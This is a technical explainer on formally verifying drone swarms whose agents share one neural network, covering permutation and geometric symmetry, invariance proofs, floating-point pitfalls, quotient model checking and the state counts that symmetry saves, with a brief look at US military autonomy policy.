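# Using Symmetry to Verify Swarms Whose Agents Share One Neural Network

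## How a swarm with one shared network works and why it is hard to check

A robot swarm is a group of robots, often small drones, that carry out a task together without a central computer steering each one. Each robot, or agent, acts on what its own sensors detect and sometimes on what nearby agents transmit. The rule that turns an agent's observations into its next action is called its policy. Engineers wrote the policies of older swarms by hand, but in a learned swarm the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the group performs well in simulation. Very often, every agent runs the same network with the same weights on its own observations. Engineers call this parameter sharing.

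Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system can never break a stated requirement, such as "no two drones collide". For swarms, the computation these proofs require grows very quickly with the number of agents. Parameter sharing can reduce that computation if the drones really are interchangeable. In that case, swapping the numbers of drone 1 and drone 2 doesn't change the problem, so a verifier (the program that searches for a proof) can solve it once for both arrangements.

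### One control step

For example, eight drones might be crossing a field towards a marker, each repeating the same cycle ten times a second. A drone's sensors measure its velocity, the direction of the marker, and the positions, relative to itself, of all drones within twenty metres. Its onboard copy of the network, the policy, turns this observation into an action, such as accelerating forward and slightly left. The motors carry out the action, while gusts and drag also affect the motion. Once all eight drones have moved slightly, their sensors produce new observations and the cycle starts again. The policy and the physical system form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation.

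Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, write such a loop as three equations. For *n* agents without memory that all run one policy α, the equations reduce to:

oᵢ(t) = obsᵢ(x(t))

aᵢ(t) = α(oᵢ(t))

x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a₁(t), …, aₙ(t))

The state x holds the positions and velocities of all the drones and whatever else matters, such as the wind. The top line gives agent i's observation of that state, and the middle line gives its action. In the last line, τ stands for the physics. It yields a set of possible next states because gusts are unpredictable, and ∈ means that the actual next state is in that set.

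In the original equations, each agent has its own policy, so the framework does not rely on parameter sharing. It also covers policies with memory, where the network carries a hidden state (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. Two drones with the same weights usually have different hidden states because they have observed different things, and the verifier must also track these states.

Sharing weights leaves designers with one network to train instead of eight. Every drone's simulated experience adjusts the same weights, so when one drone discovers a useful manoeuvre, the others can use it too. The swarm can also change size without new training, provided the network's input has the same form for any number of drones, such as the five nearest neighbours or an average over all neighbours in range. A ninth drone gets a copy of the network, but this does not guarantee that nine drones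 will fly as safely as eight.

### Testing, verification and the explosion of states

Simulation alone cannot prove that the eight drones will never collide. Starting positions and gusts vary continuously, so even a million simulated flights leave infinitely many untried. Verification has to cover every possible flight. In the definition that Hosseini and colleagues use, a system satisfies a property only if the property holds on every path, meaning every sequence of states that the loop can produce, from every allowed starting state.

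The properties to be checked are stated in linear temporal logic, a formal language that combines inequalities about the state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two examples are "always, any two drones are at least a metre apart along at least one axis" and "every drone eventually enters the target zone and stays there".

The difficulty of the problem depends first on whether the property has a time limit. Hosseini and colleagues study systems whose physics and networks are piecewise linear. They prove that checking a property over a fixed number of steps is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always ends with the right answer. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable in general, so any method can settle only some cases. One method is to look for an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that no step of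 the loop can leave.

A decidable problem can still be too large to solve in practice. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Kouvaros points out in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that working out everything such a network can output for a given range of inputs is already an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. In a closed loop, the network appears once per drone per step. A small network of 100 units, on eight drones over ten steps, therefore gives 8,000 on-off switches and up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations of them, a number with about 2,400 digits. Good solvers avoid going through every combination. Hosseini and colleagues, for instance, first compute the range of values that can reach each unit, which fixes some of the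 switches before the search begins, but each extra drone still adds another 1,000 switches.

The states of the swarm also multiply. On a coarse grid of ten by ten cells, a drone with four possible headings has 400 local states. Two drones have 400 × 400 = 160,000 joint states, five have about ten trillion, and ten have about 10²⁶. With *k* local states each, *n* agents have *k*ⁿ joint states. Computer scientists call this exponential growth the state-space explosion. According to Kouvaros, it limits model checking, the exhaustive comparison of a model with a logical formula, to systems with only a few members in practice.

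Continuous motion also produces too many cases to check one by one. A drone in three dimensions has three numbers for position and three for velocity, so ten drones have sixty, and dividing each number's range into just ten intervals produces 10⁶⁰ boxes. Verifiers for continuous motion therefore often compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains every real behaviour. The swarm is safe if this larger set is safe, but an unsafe result may come from either a real collision or a motion that no drone could make.

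Parameter sharing can make many of the joint states redundant, but it does not shrink any of these numbers by itself, since eight agents with the same network still fly in eight different places.

### Two kinds of symmetry

A swarm has permutation symmetry if swapping its agents' labels turns every possible behaviour of the swarm into another possible behaviour. For example, if drone A is ten metres west of a mast and drone B is ten metres east of it, swapping their labels puts B in the west and A in the east. If the drones are interchangeable, the same things can happen next as before, with the labels exchanged. These two states belong to one orbit, which is the set of all states that the symmetry can turn into one another. Three drones in three different places have an orbit of six states, and *n* drones have an orbit of up to *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*) states. A verifier can keep one state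 from each orbit and skip the others.

Geometric symmetry involves shifting or turning the whole scene without swapping any drones. Suppose drones A and B fly past each other over a flat, open field. If we shift the scene fifty metres north, or turn it a quarter circle about the vertical, the flight is the same except that it is shifted or turned too. A single drone can have this symmetry, and so can a group of drones that run different networks.

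The two symmetries also fail for different reasons. A mast at a fixed spot breaks shift symmetry unless the verifier moves the mast along with the drones. A steady west wind breaks rotation symmetry but not shift symmetry. Neither breaks permutation symmetry, because the mast and the wind affect A and B by the same rule.

A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output undergoes the corresponding transformation. The arrow from drone A to drone B is invariant under shifts, since moving both drones by the same amount doesn't change it. It is equivariant under a quarter turn because it turns with the scene.

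### When shared weights make the swarm symmetric

Shared weights alone are not enough for permutation symmetry. The closed loop and the question that the verifier asks about it must also meet these conditions:

- All drones have identical bodies and sensors: the same mass, motors and sensor range, and the same range of possible measurement errors.
- An observation does not depend on the order of the neighbours. If the software lists neighbours by serial number, and the network reacts differently to the first entry than to the second, then swapping two neighbours' labels changes the action. An average over the neighbours avoids this.
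- The input contains no agent label, such as a serial number.
- The environment acts on every drone by the same rule. Wind that varies from place to place is harmless, but a radio schedule that always lets drone 1 transmit first is not.
- Relabelling leaves the set of starting states unchanged. "One drone on each pad, in any assignment" passes; "drone 1 on pad 1, drone 2 on pad 2" fails.
- Relabelling leaves the property unchanged. "No drone leaves the corridor" passes, while "drone 3 does not leave the corridor" fails.

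Swapping two drones, A and B, shows why these conditions suffice. After the swap, B has the position and velocity that A had. Because their sensors are identical and the observation contains no neighbour order or label, B observes exactly what A did. The weights are the same, so B takes the action A took. The bodies are the same and the environment follows one rule for both, so B can move in exactly the ways A could. The possible next states are therefore the old ones with the labels swapped. In symbols, if x′ is a possible successor of x, then πx′ is a possible successor of πx for every relabelling π, and repeating the step extends this to the whole flight. The condition on starting states ensures that the relabelled flight begins in an allowed state, and the condition on the property ensures that it breaks the requirement exactly when the original does. If the policy has memory, the swap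 must include the hidden states, and their starting values must also meet the condition on starting states.

The agent label is the easiest of these to overlook because it doesn't change the shared weights. For example, a network might learn that when two drones meet head-on, the one with an even serial number climbs and the one with an odd number dives. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it means the same weights produce two policies, depending on the label. If an odd drone in the west swaps labels with an even drone in the east, the western drone climbs instead of diving.

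If only the starting set breaks the symmetry, because every drone always takes off from its own pad, the verifier can fix this by adding all the other assignments of drones to pads. The verdict stays the same, since each added flight is a relabelled copy of one that was already there. Unequal hardware is harder to handle, and no factory builds two identical drones. The trained network must also ignore the order of its inputs, which its architecture has to guarantee or somebody has to check.

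### Military swarms

The number of drones in flight matters most when an opponent is shooting at them. Suppose twenty drones set out and fourteen arrive. A proof for twenty drones does not cover the remaining fourteen, because their observations differ with six drones gone, and so their actions may too. A verifier can allow for losses by giving each drone an extra local state, "destroyed". This makes the model larger, but the proof then covers any number of drones up to twenty, though no more than that.

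The more ambitious aim is parameterised verification, a proof for every possible number of agents at once. Kouvaros notes that this problem is undecidable in general, even for agents built from one template, but becomes decidable under restrictions on the agents or the property. He adds that verifying a search-and-rescue swarm requires proving both that the robots will cover the area and that a local fault will not spread through their interactions and disrupt the whole search. The same point applies to losses.

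The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the official US text on checking such weapons. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software and realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that no rule for a single member specifies, so the phrase fits swarms well. The directive requires "sufficient confidence", not mathematical proof, though a proof could add to that confidence without replacing the tests. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a swarm that only scouts.

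Changes after the initial operational tests call for further checks, and each new "operating state" needs its own tests. But the Department of Defense defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, so it is open to interpretation whether a swarm of twenty drones enters a new operating state when it loses six. For weapons that need approval from senior officials, a substantial change to the algorithms also requires a new review. This rule matters for swarms that share one network, because retraining the network changes every drone at once.

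The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, required the Secretary of War to update this directive within 90 days, by early September, and requires a review every year after that. It also calls for standardised methods for testing and verifying AI for national security, with publication only "where appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported after the signing that the directive was last updated in January 2023, and as of early December 2026 that version appears to be the latest public one.

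Neither the directive nor the memorandum identifies a swarm in service or describes a learned policy. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether any armed swarm in service runs one shared network, let alone whether its drones meet the conditions for permutation symmetry.

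## Showing that a trained network has the symmetry

Reading the swarm's specification is enough to check most of the conditions for permutation symmetry. It is harder to tell whether the network's output depends on the order of the neighbours, because that may depend on the trained weights.

Engineers can choose an architecture whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs, whatever its weights, or they can train an ordinary network and then try to repair it or prove that it has the symmetry.

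### Building the symmetry in

Suppose a drone's network computes how hard to brake from the distances to three neighbours ahead, which are 2, 5 and 9 metres. An ordinary network receives the distances as a list and has a separate weight for each position. With a single unit and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.4. If the same distances are listed as 9, 5, 2, the output is 6.2, so the drone brakes almost twice as hard even though its neighbours are in the same places.

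The Deep Sets architecture avoids this by adding the neighbours up:

f(x₁, …, xₖ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₖ))

Here φ and ρ are two networks. Each neighbour's data xⱼ passes through the same φ, and ρ turns the sum of the results into the output. If φ(d) = max(0, 6 − d) and ρ(s) = 0.2s, the three distances give 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 5, so the output is 1.0 in all six orders. Other weights would change the output, but it would still be the same for every order, so a verifier can establish the symmetry from the architecture alone.

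Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *Neural-Swarm*, used this formula on real quadrotors that flew close together. Their network predicts the force that the air from neighbouring drones exerts on a drone, rather than acting as the policy, and a conventional controller compensates for that force. The computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours. A small microcontroller on the drone needs about 0.55 milliseconds to run each of the two networks once, and less than 4 milliseconds for the whole prediction with up to six neighbours. After training on flights with three drones, the network also gave good predictions for five.

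In principle, using a sum loses no generality. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that every continuous, permutation-invariant function of a fixed number of inputs has the Deep Sets form, although ρ may need far more inputs than the original function. In practice, Deep Sets is highly sensitive to how neighbours are combined, according to the survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024). An average, for example, is the same for one neighbour at two metres as for three neighbours at two metres. A sum distinguishes these cases, but it grows with the number of neighbours and may reach values that ρ was not trained on.

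In a graph network, each drone repeatedly sums the messages from its neighbours, computes a new message from the result and sends it on, so information travels further with every round. Attention, the mechanism inside transformers, uses a weighted sum. It computes each neighbour's weight from that neighbour's data and the drone's own, so each neighbour keeps the same weight when the list is reordered. Language models also label each word with its position because word order affects meaning, but labelling a drone's neighbours by their position in the list would break the symmetry.

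### Averaging over all the orders

An engineer who wants to keep an ordinary network f can run it on every transformed version of the input and average the outputs:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

G is the group of transformations, here all orderings of the neighbours, and |G| is the number of transformations in it. Reordering the input only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so f̄ is exactly invariant. In the braking example, f̄ is 4.8 for every ordering. If the output should rotate with the scene, as a direction of flight does, each term must be rotated back before it is added, so f(gx) becomes g⁻¹f(gx).

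The method runs the network once per transformation. Quarter turns need only four runs, but five neighbours can be ordered in 120 ways and eight in 40,320. At 0.55 milliseconds per run, five neighbours would take 66 milliseconds, which fits into a control step of a tenth of a second, but six would take 0.4 seconds, which does not. The network to be verified also grows, and for five neighbours a network of 100 units becomes one of 12,000. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation, but then the symmetry holds only approximately.

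For geometric symmetries, a single run of the network can be enough. In *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues, 2025), each drone converts its observations into its own frame of reference, runs a network on the result, and converts the output back. This method, called canonicalisation, works with any network because the frame turns with the scene, so the network receives the same numbers whichever way the scene faces. The counterpart for neighbour order is sorting, which has its own problems.

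### Proving it after training

A proof of invariance has to compare two runs of the network. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) uses loans to show how this differs from checking a single run. One run is enough to check that a person with no income gets no loan, but it takes two to check that a person who was refused a loan would still be refused on a lower income. Similarly, a braking value of 3.4 violates invariance only because the network computes 6.2 for the same neighbours in another order.

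A verifier built for single runs can still check the symmetry if it is given two copies of the network side by side, one with the original input and one with the reordered input, and bounds the difference between their outputs. With 100 ReLU units per copy, this raises the number of on-off combinations from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) expresses invariance under all orders as a logical formula and shows that such formulas are decidable for ReLU networks, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them given enough time.

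Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, built a faster prover for this one kind of property. For all inputs x within given bounds, it tries to show that

|σₒᵤₜ(N(x)) − N(σᵢₙ(x))| ≤ M

where N is the network, σᵢₙ reorders the inputs, σₒᵤₜ reorders the outputs to match, and M is a tolerance. The prover still follows both runs, but it avoids most of the case distinctions. Working forward from the input, it computes an over-approximation of the values that the two runs can reach at each layer. It groups together ReLU units whose inputs always have the same sign, since these switch on and off together, and a symmetric network has larger groups. Working backward from the output, it computes a set of values that are certain to end within the tolerance. If the reachable values lie inside this safe set at any layer, the proof is complete.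 Otherwise the prover looks for an actual input that violates the property, and if it finds none, the result is inconclusive.

The test networks were meant to mark the largest of *n* numbers, so shifting every input by one place should shift the outputs by one place too. On hand-built networks with this symmetry, the prover took from 0.07 seconds for three inputs to 2.3 seconds for ten. Marabou, a general-purpose verifier run on two copies of the network, took 4.8 seconds for three inputs and reached the time limit of about 100 seconds on every larger network.

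For trained networks, by contrast, the prover found violations in 37 of 40 cases, covering eight sizes and five tolerances, and was inconclusive in the other three. Marabou found a violation in one of those three and proved the property in the other two. For one network with four inputs, the property held on 100 per cent of the test inputs at a tolerance of 0.9, yet both tools found a violation. The outputs are supposed to be 0 or 1, so a violation this large is close to a complete reversal. Training on a perfectly symmetric task did not make the networks symmetric. *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) likewise describes permutation invariance as hard to learn from data, because there are so many permutations. This is a strong argument for building the symmetry into a new swarm's network.

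Even a successful proof of this kind would have covered only cyclic shifts, which produce three of the six orders of three inputs. The expression (a − b)(b − c)(c − a), for instance, keeps its value under every shift but changes sign when two inputs are swapped. Combining shifts by one position with swaps of the first two inputs produces all *n*! orders. If the bounds are the same for every input, a verifier therefore needs only two exact proofs, one for the shift and one for the swap. If the proofs only show that outputs agree within a tolerance, the errors can add up with each shift or swap.

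Newer methods may help. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, also track the difference between the two runs at every unit, and they split the problem by the sign of that difference. They call the field "much underexplored". Their 817 test problems concern whether similar inputs give similar outputs. Permutations are probably harder for this approach, because swapping a neighbour at two metres with one at nine makes the two runs differ widely from the start.

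### Leaks in the surrounding software

Sorting the neighbours by distance before they enter an ordinary network removes the effect of their original order, except when two are equally far away. Many sorting routines leave tied neighbours in their original order, which may be the order of their serial numbers. Ties can easily occur, because digital sensors round their measurements and a drone inside a square formation has four neighbours at the same distance. The software can break ties by bearing and then by velocity, so that the only neighbours still tied have identical data and their order makes no difference. However, measuring bearing from north would break rotation symmetry.

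Keeping only the *k* nearest neighbours causes a similar problem. If the network accepts five neighbours and two drones tie for fifth place, the rule that breaks the tie must not use their serial numbers. Alternatively, the verifier can let either drone drop out, an over-approximation that restores the symmetry.

The sum in Deep Sets can also depend on the order of its inputs, because computers round after each addition. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. In an example in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), 39 of 45 sums of distances differed when the distances were added in two different orders. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers using floating-point arithmetic can compute functions that are not permutation-equivariant, even though the same architecture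 is equivariant in exact arithmetic. On graphics processors, parallel additions may also finish in an unpredictable order, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) lists graph networks among the affected systems.

Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which side of a threshold a value falls on, and a proof that merges states assumes exact equality. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) suggests adding the numbers in order of size, whichever neighbour they came from. *CertiSum* (2026) describes an accumulator wide enough to need no rounding until the end, so it gives the same bits in any order. Rounding every term to a fixed grid first, as in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, also works for sums but loses very small values. A verifier can instead leave the software unchanged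 and allow for a small error in every action.

### Symmetries nobody asked for

An architecture can also have more symmetry than its designers wanted. Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein (2026), in *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML*, trace this to three causes. The first is that the network's functions have too much symmetry. For example, a network that receives only the lengths of two arrows and their dot product is invariant under rotation, as intended, but it also gives the same output for the mirror image, so it could never learn a rule such as "swerve right". The second is that one operation inside the network merges inputs that should stay distinct. The third is a wrong assumption about how a quantity transforms, such as assuming that a vortex's spin stays the same in a mirror, as a temperature does, when it actually reverses.

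A basic graph network gives the same output when its nodes are relabelled, as its designers intend, but it also merges some graphs that are different, giving the same output for any two that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot tell apart. This test gives every node the same colour, then repeatedly updates each node's colour from its own and its neighbours' colours. Suppose six drones with a sensor range of twelve metres fly either in a ring, each ten metres from the next, or in two triangles with ten-metre sides, out of range of each other. In both formations every drone has two neighbours at ten metres, so all the colours stay equal, and a graph network that receives only distances computes the same action for every drone in both. Training therefore cannot teach these drones to detect that the swarm has split.

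Adding the angle between neighbours to the input would fix this, because that angle is 120 degrees in the ring and 60 in the triangles. Hume and colleagues add such features in nine case studies, and performance improves in all of them. However, each added feature removes only the symmetries it targets. Hume and colleagues prove that finding all the symmetries of an architecture is in general at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling.

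For a verifier, an unwanted symmetry in the network is much less dangerous than a missing one. If the verifier relies on a symmetry the network lacks, it may merge two states that lead to different behaviour and skip the one that ends in a collision, which makes the proof unsound. If the network has an extra symmetry, a verifier that analyses the actual network will account for the resulting limits on what the network can do, and if these lead to a crash, a sound proof of safety cannot succeed. However, the verifier must not treat the ring and the triangles as one state. The network's output is the same for both, but the drones are in different places and can hit different things, so the closed loop does not have this symmetry.

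### When the best policy is symmetric

Whether a symmetry is worth imposing depends on the task and the physics. Bousias and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is equivariant under a geometric symmetry if three conditions hold. The cost that the swarm tries to minimise must be invariant. The robots' dynamics must be equivariant, so that a transformed state and action lead to the correspondingly transformed motion. The transformation must also leave each robot's neighbours unchanged, which shifts and rotations do if the neighbours are all the robots within a certain distance. Under these conditions, designers can consider only equivariant policies without losing the best one.

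Training may not find the optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained network will be equivariant. The proof also assumes that there is only one best action. If two drones meet head-on, for example, and passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, a policy that always goes right is optimal but lacks mirror symmetry.

Quadrotors fail the condition on dynamics for general rotations, because gravity has a fixed direction. Bousias and colleagues therefore put an ordinary network after the equivariant one, so the policy can depart from the symmetry where the physics requires it. In simulations with eight quadrotors, adding the geometric symmetry to an existing attention-based policy cut the rate of collisions between drones, averaged over eight scenarios, from about 17 to about 4 per cent. With the added network, though, a verifier can no longer assume the complete policy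 is rotation symmetric. It can still use permutation symmetry, because the added network processes each drone's result separately, after the information from its neighbours has been averaged.

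## Proofs that interchangeable states can be merged, and the most this saves

A verifier can safely keep one state from each orbit and skip the rest. This needs proof because verification concerns whole flights, and a flight through the smaller model might join steps that no real swarm could take one after the other. Computer scientists ruled this out in the 1990s for programs made of many identical processes. Their proofs rely only on the symmetry of the processes, so they also hold for drones that run copies of one network.

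### The quotient theorem

Suppose *n* drones shuttle through a narrow gap in a wall, and a drone enters only when the gap is empty. Each drone is either waiting or in the gap. If all start out waiting, the swarm can reach *n* + 1 states: the gap is empty, or one of the *n* drones is in it. Emerson and Sistla (1996), in *Symmetry and Model Checking*, use the same example with computer processes that take turns in a critical section. The quotient model has only two states, "gap empty" and "drone 1 in the gap", where drone 1 represents whichever drone is there. An arrow leads from one orbit to another whenever some state in the first can step to some state in the second.

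The theorem concerns a model M, a property f and a group G of relabellings. Every relabelling in G must turn steps of M into steps of M. It must also preserve the truth of every part of f that describes a single moment, such as "at most one drone is in the gap". Then, for every state s,

M, s ⊨ f if and only if M/G, s̄ ⊨ f

where M/G is the quotient model, s̄ is the representative of s, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The property can be any formula of CTL\*, a logic that includes all of linear temporal logic and can also express that something remains possible.

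One half of the proof follows directly from how we defined the quotient's arrows. If we replace each state of a flight in the full model with its representative, we get a flight in the quotient.

For the other half, suppose the quotient has an arrow from orbit A to orbit B, and the swarm is in some state s in A. The arrow only guarantees that some state u in A has a step to some state v in B, and u may not be s. But u and s are in the same orbit, so some relabelling π turns u into s. By symmetry, π also turns the step from u to v into a step from s to π(v), which is in B because it is in the same orbit as v. The same argument, starting from π(v), gives the next step, and so on until the flight ends.

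Matching flights then either both satisfy the property or both violate it. At each moment their states differ only by a relabelling in G, which doesn't change whether the parts of f that describe a single moment are true. The truth of formulas built with operators such as "always" and "until" depends only on whether those parts are true at successive moments, so it is also the same for both flights. Emerson and Sistla prove this by induction, working from the innermost parts of the formula outwards.

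Because the theorem holds in both directions, merging states causes no false alarms. Every collision in the quotient corresponds to a collision in the full model, which an over-approximation does not guarantee. If the full model over-approximates the behavior of real drones, the false alarms this causes remain after merging.

The condition on the property is easy to violate. Miller, Donaldson and Calder give a two-process example in *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking* that amounts to the claim "drone 2 is never in the gap". The claim is true in the quotient, where the representative always has drone 1 in the gap, but false in the full model.

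A verifier can build the quotient without building the full model. *Better Verification Through Symmetry* (Ip and Dill, 1993) describes a search that starts from the representatives of the starting states and computes which states can come next. It replaces each new state with its representative and stores that representative if it isn't already stored. The search ends when it finds no new representatives.

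This requires knowing the symmetry in advance. Ip and Dill get it from the description of the system, using a special data type for labels. A program may compare these labels for equality but may not rank them, add them or write them as fixed numbers, so a rule that even-numbered drones climb and odd-numbered drones dive would not compile. For a learned swarm, these restrictions only cover the software around the network, and the network needs one of the guarantees from the previous section.

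### Counting the states that remain

When all agents are interchangeable, two states are in the same orbit exactly when they have the same number of agents in each local state. The verifier can therefore store only these counts, which is called a counter abstraction. Although it is called an abstraction, it keeps all the information that a symmetric property could depend on. Miller and colleagues trace its use in this kind of model checking to Emerson and Trefler.

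To count the possible descriptions, write a star for each agent and a bar between neighbouring local states. With three drones and three zones, ★★||★ means two drones in the first zone, none in the second and one in the third. Every arrangement of *n* stars and *k* − 1 bars is a different description, so their number is

C(n + k − 1, n) = (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

For three drones in three zones this gives 10 descriptions instead of 27 joint states. Larger swarms save much more:

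| Agents (n) | Local states (k) | Joint states (kⁿ) | States after merging | Reduction factor | Ceiling (n!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10¹² | 293,930 | 3.4 million | 479,001,600 |
| 12 | 100 | 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 254 million | 479,001,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 million | 3,628,800 |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10⁸⁷ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

Merging cannot shrink the model by more than a factor of *n*!, because no orbit has more than *n*! states. Orbits are smaller when agents share a local state, because swapping those agents changes nothing. If all the agents are in the same local state, the orbit has one member. With twelve agents and ten local states, some agents must share a state, so even the largest orbits have only 12!/4, or about 120 million, members. The average orbit has 3.4 million, which is the reduction factor in the first row.

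With a hundred local states, most agents are in a state that no other agent shares, and the reduction reaches about half of the ceiling. But more states remain than before, 3.9 × 10¹⁵, which is far too many to go through one by one. The third row is the coarse grid from the beginning, with ten by ten cells and four headings. The reduction comes within about a tenth of its ceiling but still leaves 3.2 × 10¹⁹ states for ten drones.

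The method works best with many agents that have few local states each, as in the last row. When *k* is fixed, the number of merged states grows only as a power of *n*, and this is the case where Emerson and Sistla promise exponential savings. The method therefore suits a protocol in which each drone is "waiting", "asking" or "leading". A network that steers by distances in metres usually needs a much finer grid, and so more local states per agent.

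These formulas count every conceivable state, but a search visits only the states the swarm can reach. Rohloff and Lafortune's *Symmetry Reductions for a Class of Discrete-Event Systems* reduces a leader-selection protocol for four drones, each with ten local states, from 2,707 reachable states to 246. That is a factor of 11, compared with a maximum of 24.

Miller and colleagues warn that keeping a separate counter for each local state becomes infeasible as agents get more complex, because the number of local states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe one agent. A drone with six coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, has a million local states, so ten such drones would need a million counters, nearly all of them zero. A sorted list of the drones' local states contains the same information in ten entries.

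### Continuous motion

The argument about matching flights does not require a finite number of states, so it also covers drones that move continuously. For example, the joint state of two drones on a line is a point in a square, with one drone's position on each axis. Swapping the drones reflects the square in its diagonal, so the verifier only needs to check the triangle on one side, which has half the area. For *n* drones in space, the verifier can require that drone 1 starts furthest west, drone 2 next, and so on. This leaves 1/*n*! of the volume of starting states if every assignment of drones to places is an allowed start. The drones may overtake one another later, because the ordering applies only to the start.

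Merging interchangeable states doesn't change the number of dimensions. Ten drones still have sixty coordinates, and with ten intervals per coordinate, the number of boxes falls from 10⁶⁰ to about 3 × 10⁵³. This division by 10! is equivalent to reducing the number of boxes per drone by a factor of about 4.5, from a million to 220,000. If the verifier then needs thirteen intervals per coordinate instead of ten, the number of boxes rises by a factor of almost seven million, which more than cancels the 3.6-million-fold reduction from symmetry. The number of boxes therefore still grows exponentially with the number of drones when the grid is fine compared with the size of the swarm.

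Merging sometimes saves nothing. If every drone starts on its own pad, the starting set contains only one of the *n*! assignments, so there are no copies to remove. Copies can appear later, when drones trade places in flight. Twelve drones flying single file down a narrow tunnel never trade places, so a verifier that starts from one fixed order gains nothing from merging.

### One drone or one pair on behalf of all

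Symmetry also reduces the number of properties to check. Suppose every drone must stay inside a corridor, and on some flight drone 7 leaves it. Swapping labels 1 and 7 gives another possible flight, on which drone 1 leaves. So if drone 1 never leaves the corridor, no drone does. Emerson and Sistla prove this for a single starting state that no relabelling changes, such as all processes idle. Drones cannot all start in the same place, but the argument still holds if relabelling preserves the set of starting states and the proof for drone 1 covers all of them.

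In a counter abstraction, this reduction can increase the number of states to check. "Every drone is in the corridor" is a symmetric property, so for twelve drones with ten local states each, a verifier can check it directly on the 293,930 merged states. To check drone 1 alone, the verifier must track drone 1 separately and merge only the states of the other eleven, which gives 10 × C(20, 11) = 1,679,600 states.

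Singling out one drone is useful when the property follows individual drones over time, as in "whenever a drone asks to use the gap, it eventually gets through". This property treats all drones alike, but it contains a separate requirement for each one, and the quotient can't show whether the drone that gets through is the one that asked. Emerson and Sistla point out that the only relabelling that preserves every part of such a formula is the one that changes nothing, so the basic method merges no states. If we check the requirement for drone 1 alone, we can merge states that differ only by relabelling the other eleven, which leaves 1,679,600 states instead of 10¹².

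If the model lets agents act in any order, drone 1 might wait forever because the others always go first, so verifiers usually add a fairness assumption, for example that no drone ready to move is passed over forever. *Utilizing Symmetry when Model Checking under Fairness Assumptions* (Emerson and Sistla, 1994) notes that the basic quotient method gives no reduction under the standard assumptions of this kind. One remedy is to mark each arrow of the quotient with the relabelling it involves, so that the verifier can track where a particular drone has gone. For properties of one agent at a time, Emerson and Sistla show that this tracking multiplies the size of the search by the number of agents and by the size of a small automaton that represents the property. Drones that all act at every tick of a common clock don't need a fairness assumption about whose turn it is.

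A collision involves two drones, and eight drones form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs. Relabelling can turn any pair into drones 1 and 2, so a proof for drones 1 and 2 covers all 28. The model must still include the other six drones, because they affect what drones 1 and 2 observe, and one of them may force the pair together by cutting across its path. With the small network from the first section, eight drones over ten steps gave 8,000 on-off switches, and checking one pair involves all of them.

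After choosing the pair, the verifier can still order the six remaining drones from west to east at the start, and separately order the two in the pair. This leaves 1/(6! × 2) = 1/1,440 of the starting volume. The verifier also answers one question instead of 28, so the total saving is a factor of 28 × 1,440 = 40,320, which is 8!. Reducing the property and reducing the states use the same symmetry, so combining them does not exceed the maximum saving.

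### Finding the representative

Each time the search produces a new state, the verifier has to check whether it already has a state from the same orbit. This is the orbit problem, which asks whether any relabelling in a given group turns one state into another. Clarke, Emerson and colleagues, in *Symmetry Reductions in Model Checking*, prove that for arbitrary groups it is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same except for the names of their nodes. Nobody appears to have found a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism, and there is none among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of what an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7. A common choice of representative for an orbit is its first member in dictionary order, which is NP-hard to find in general.

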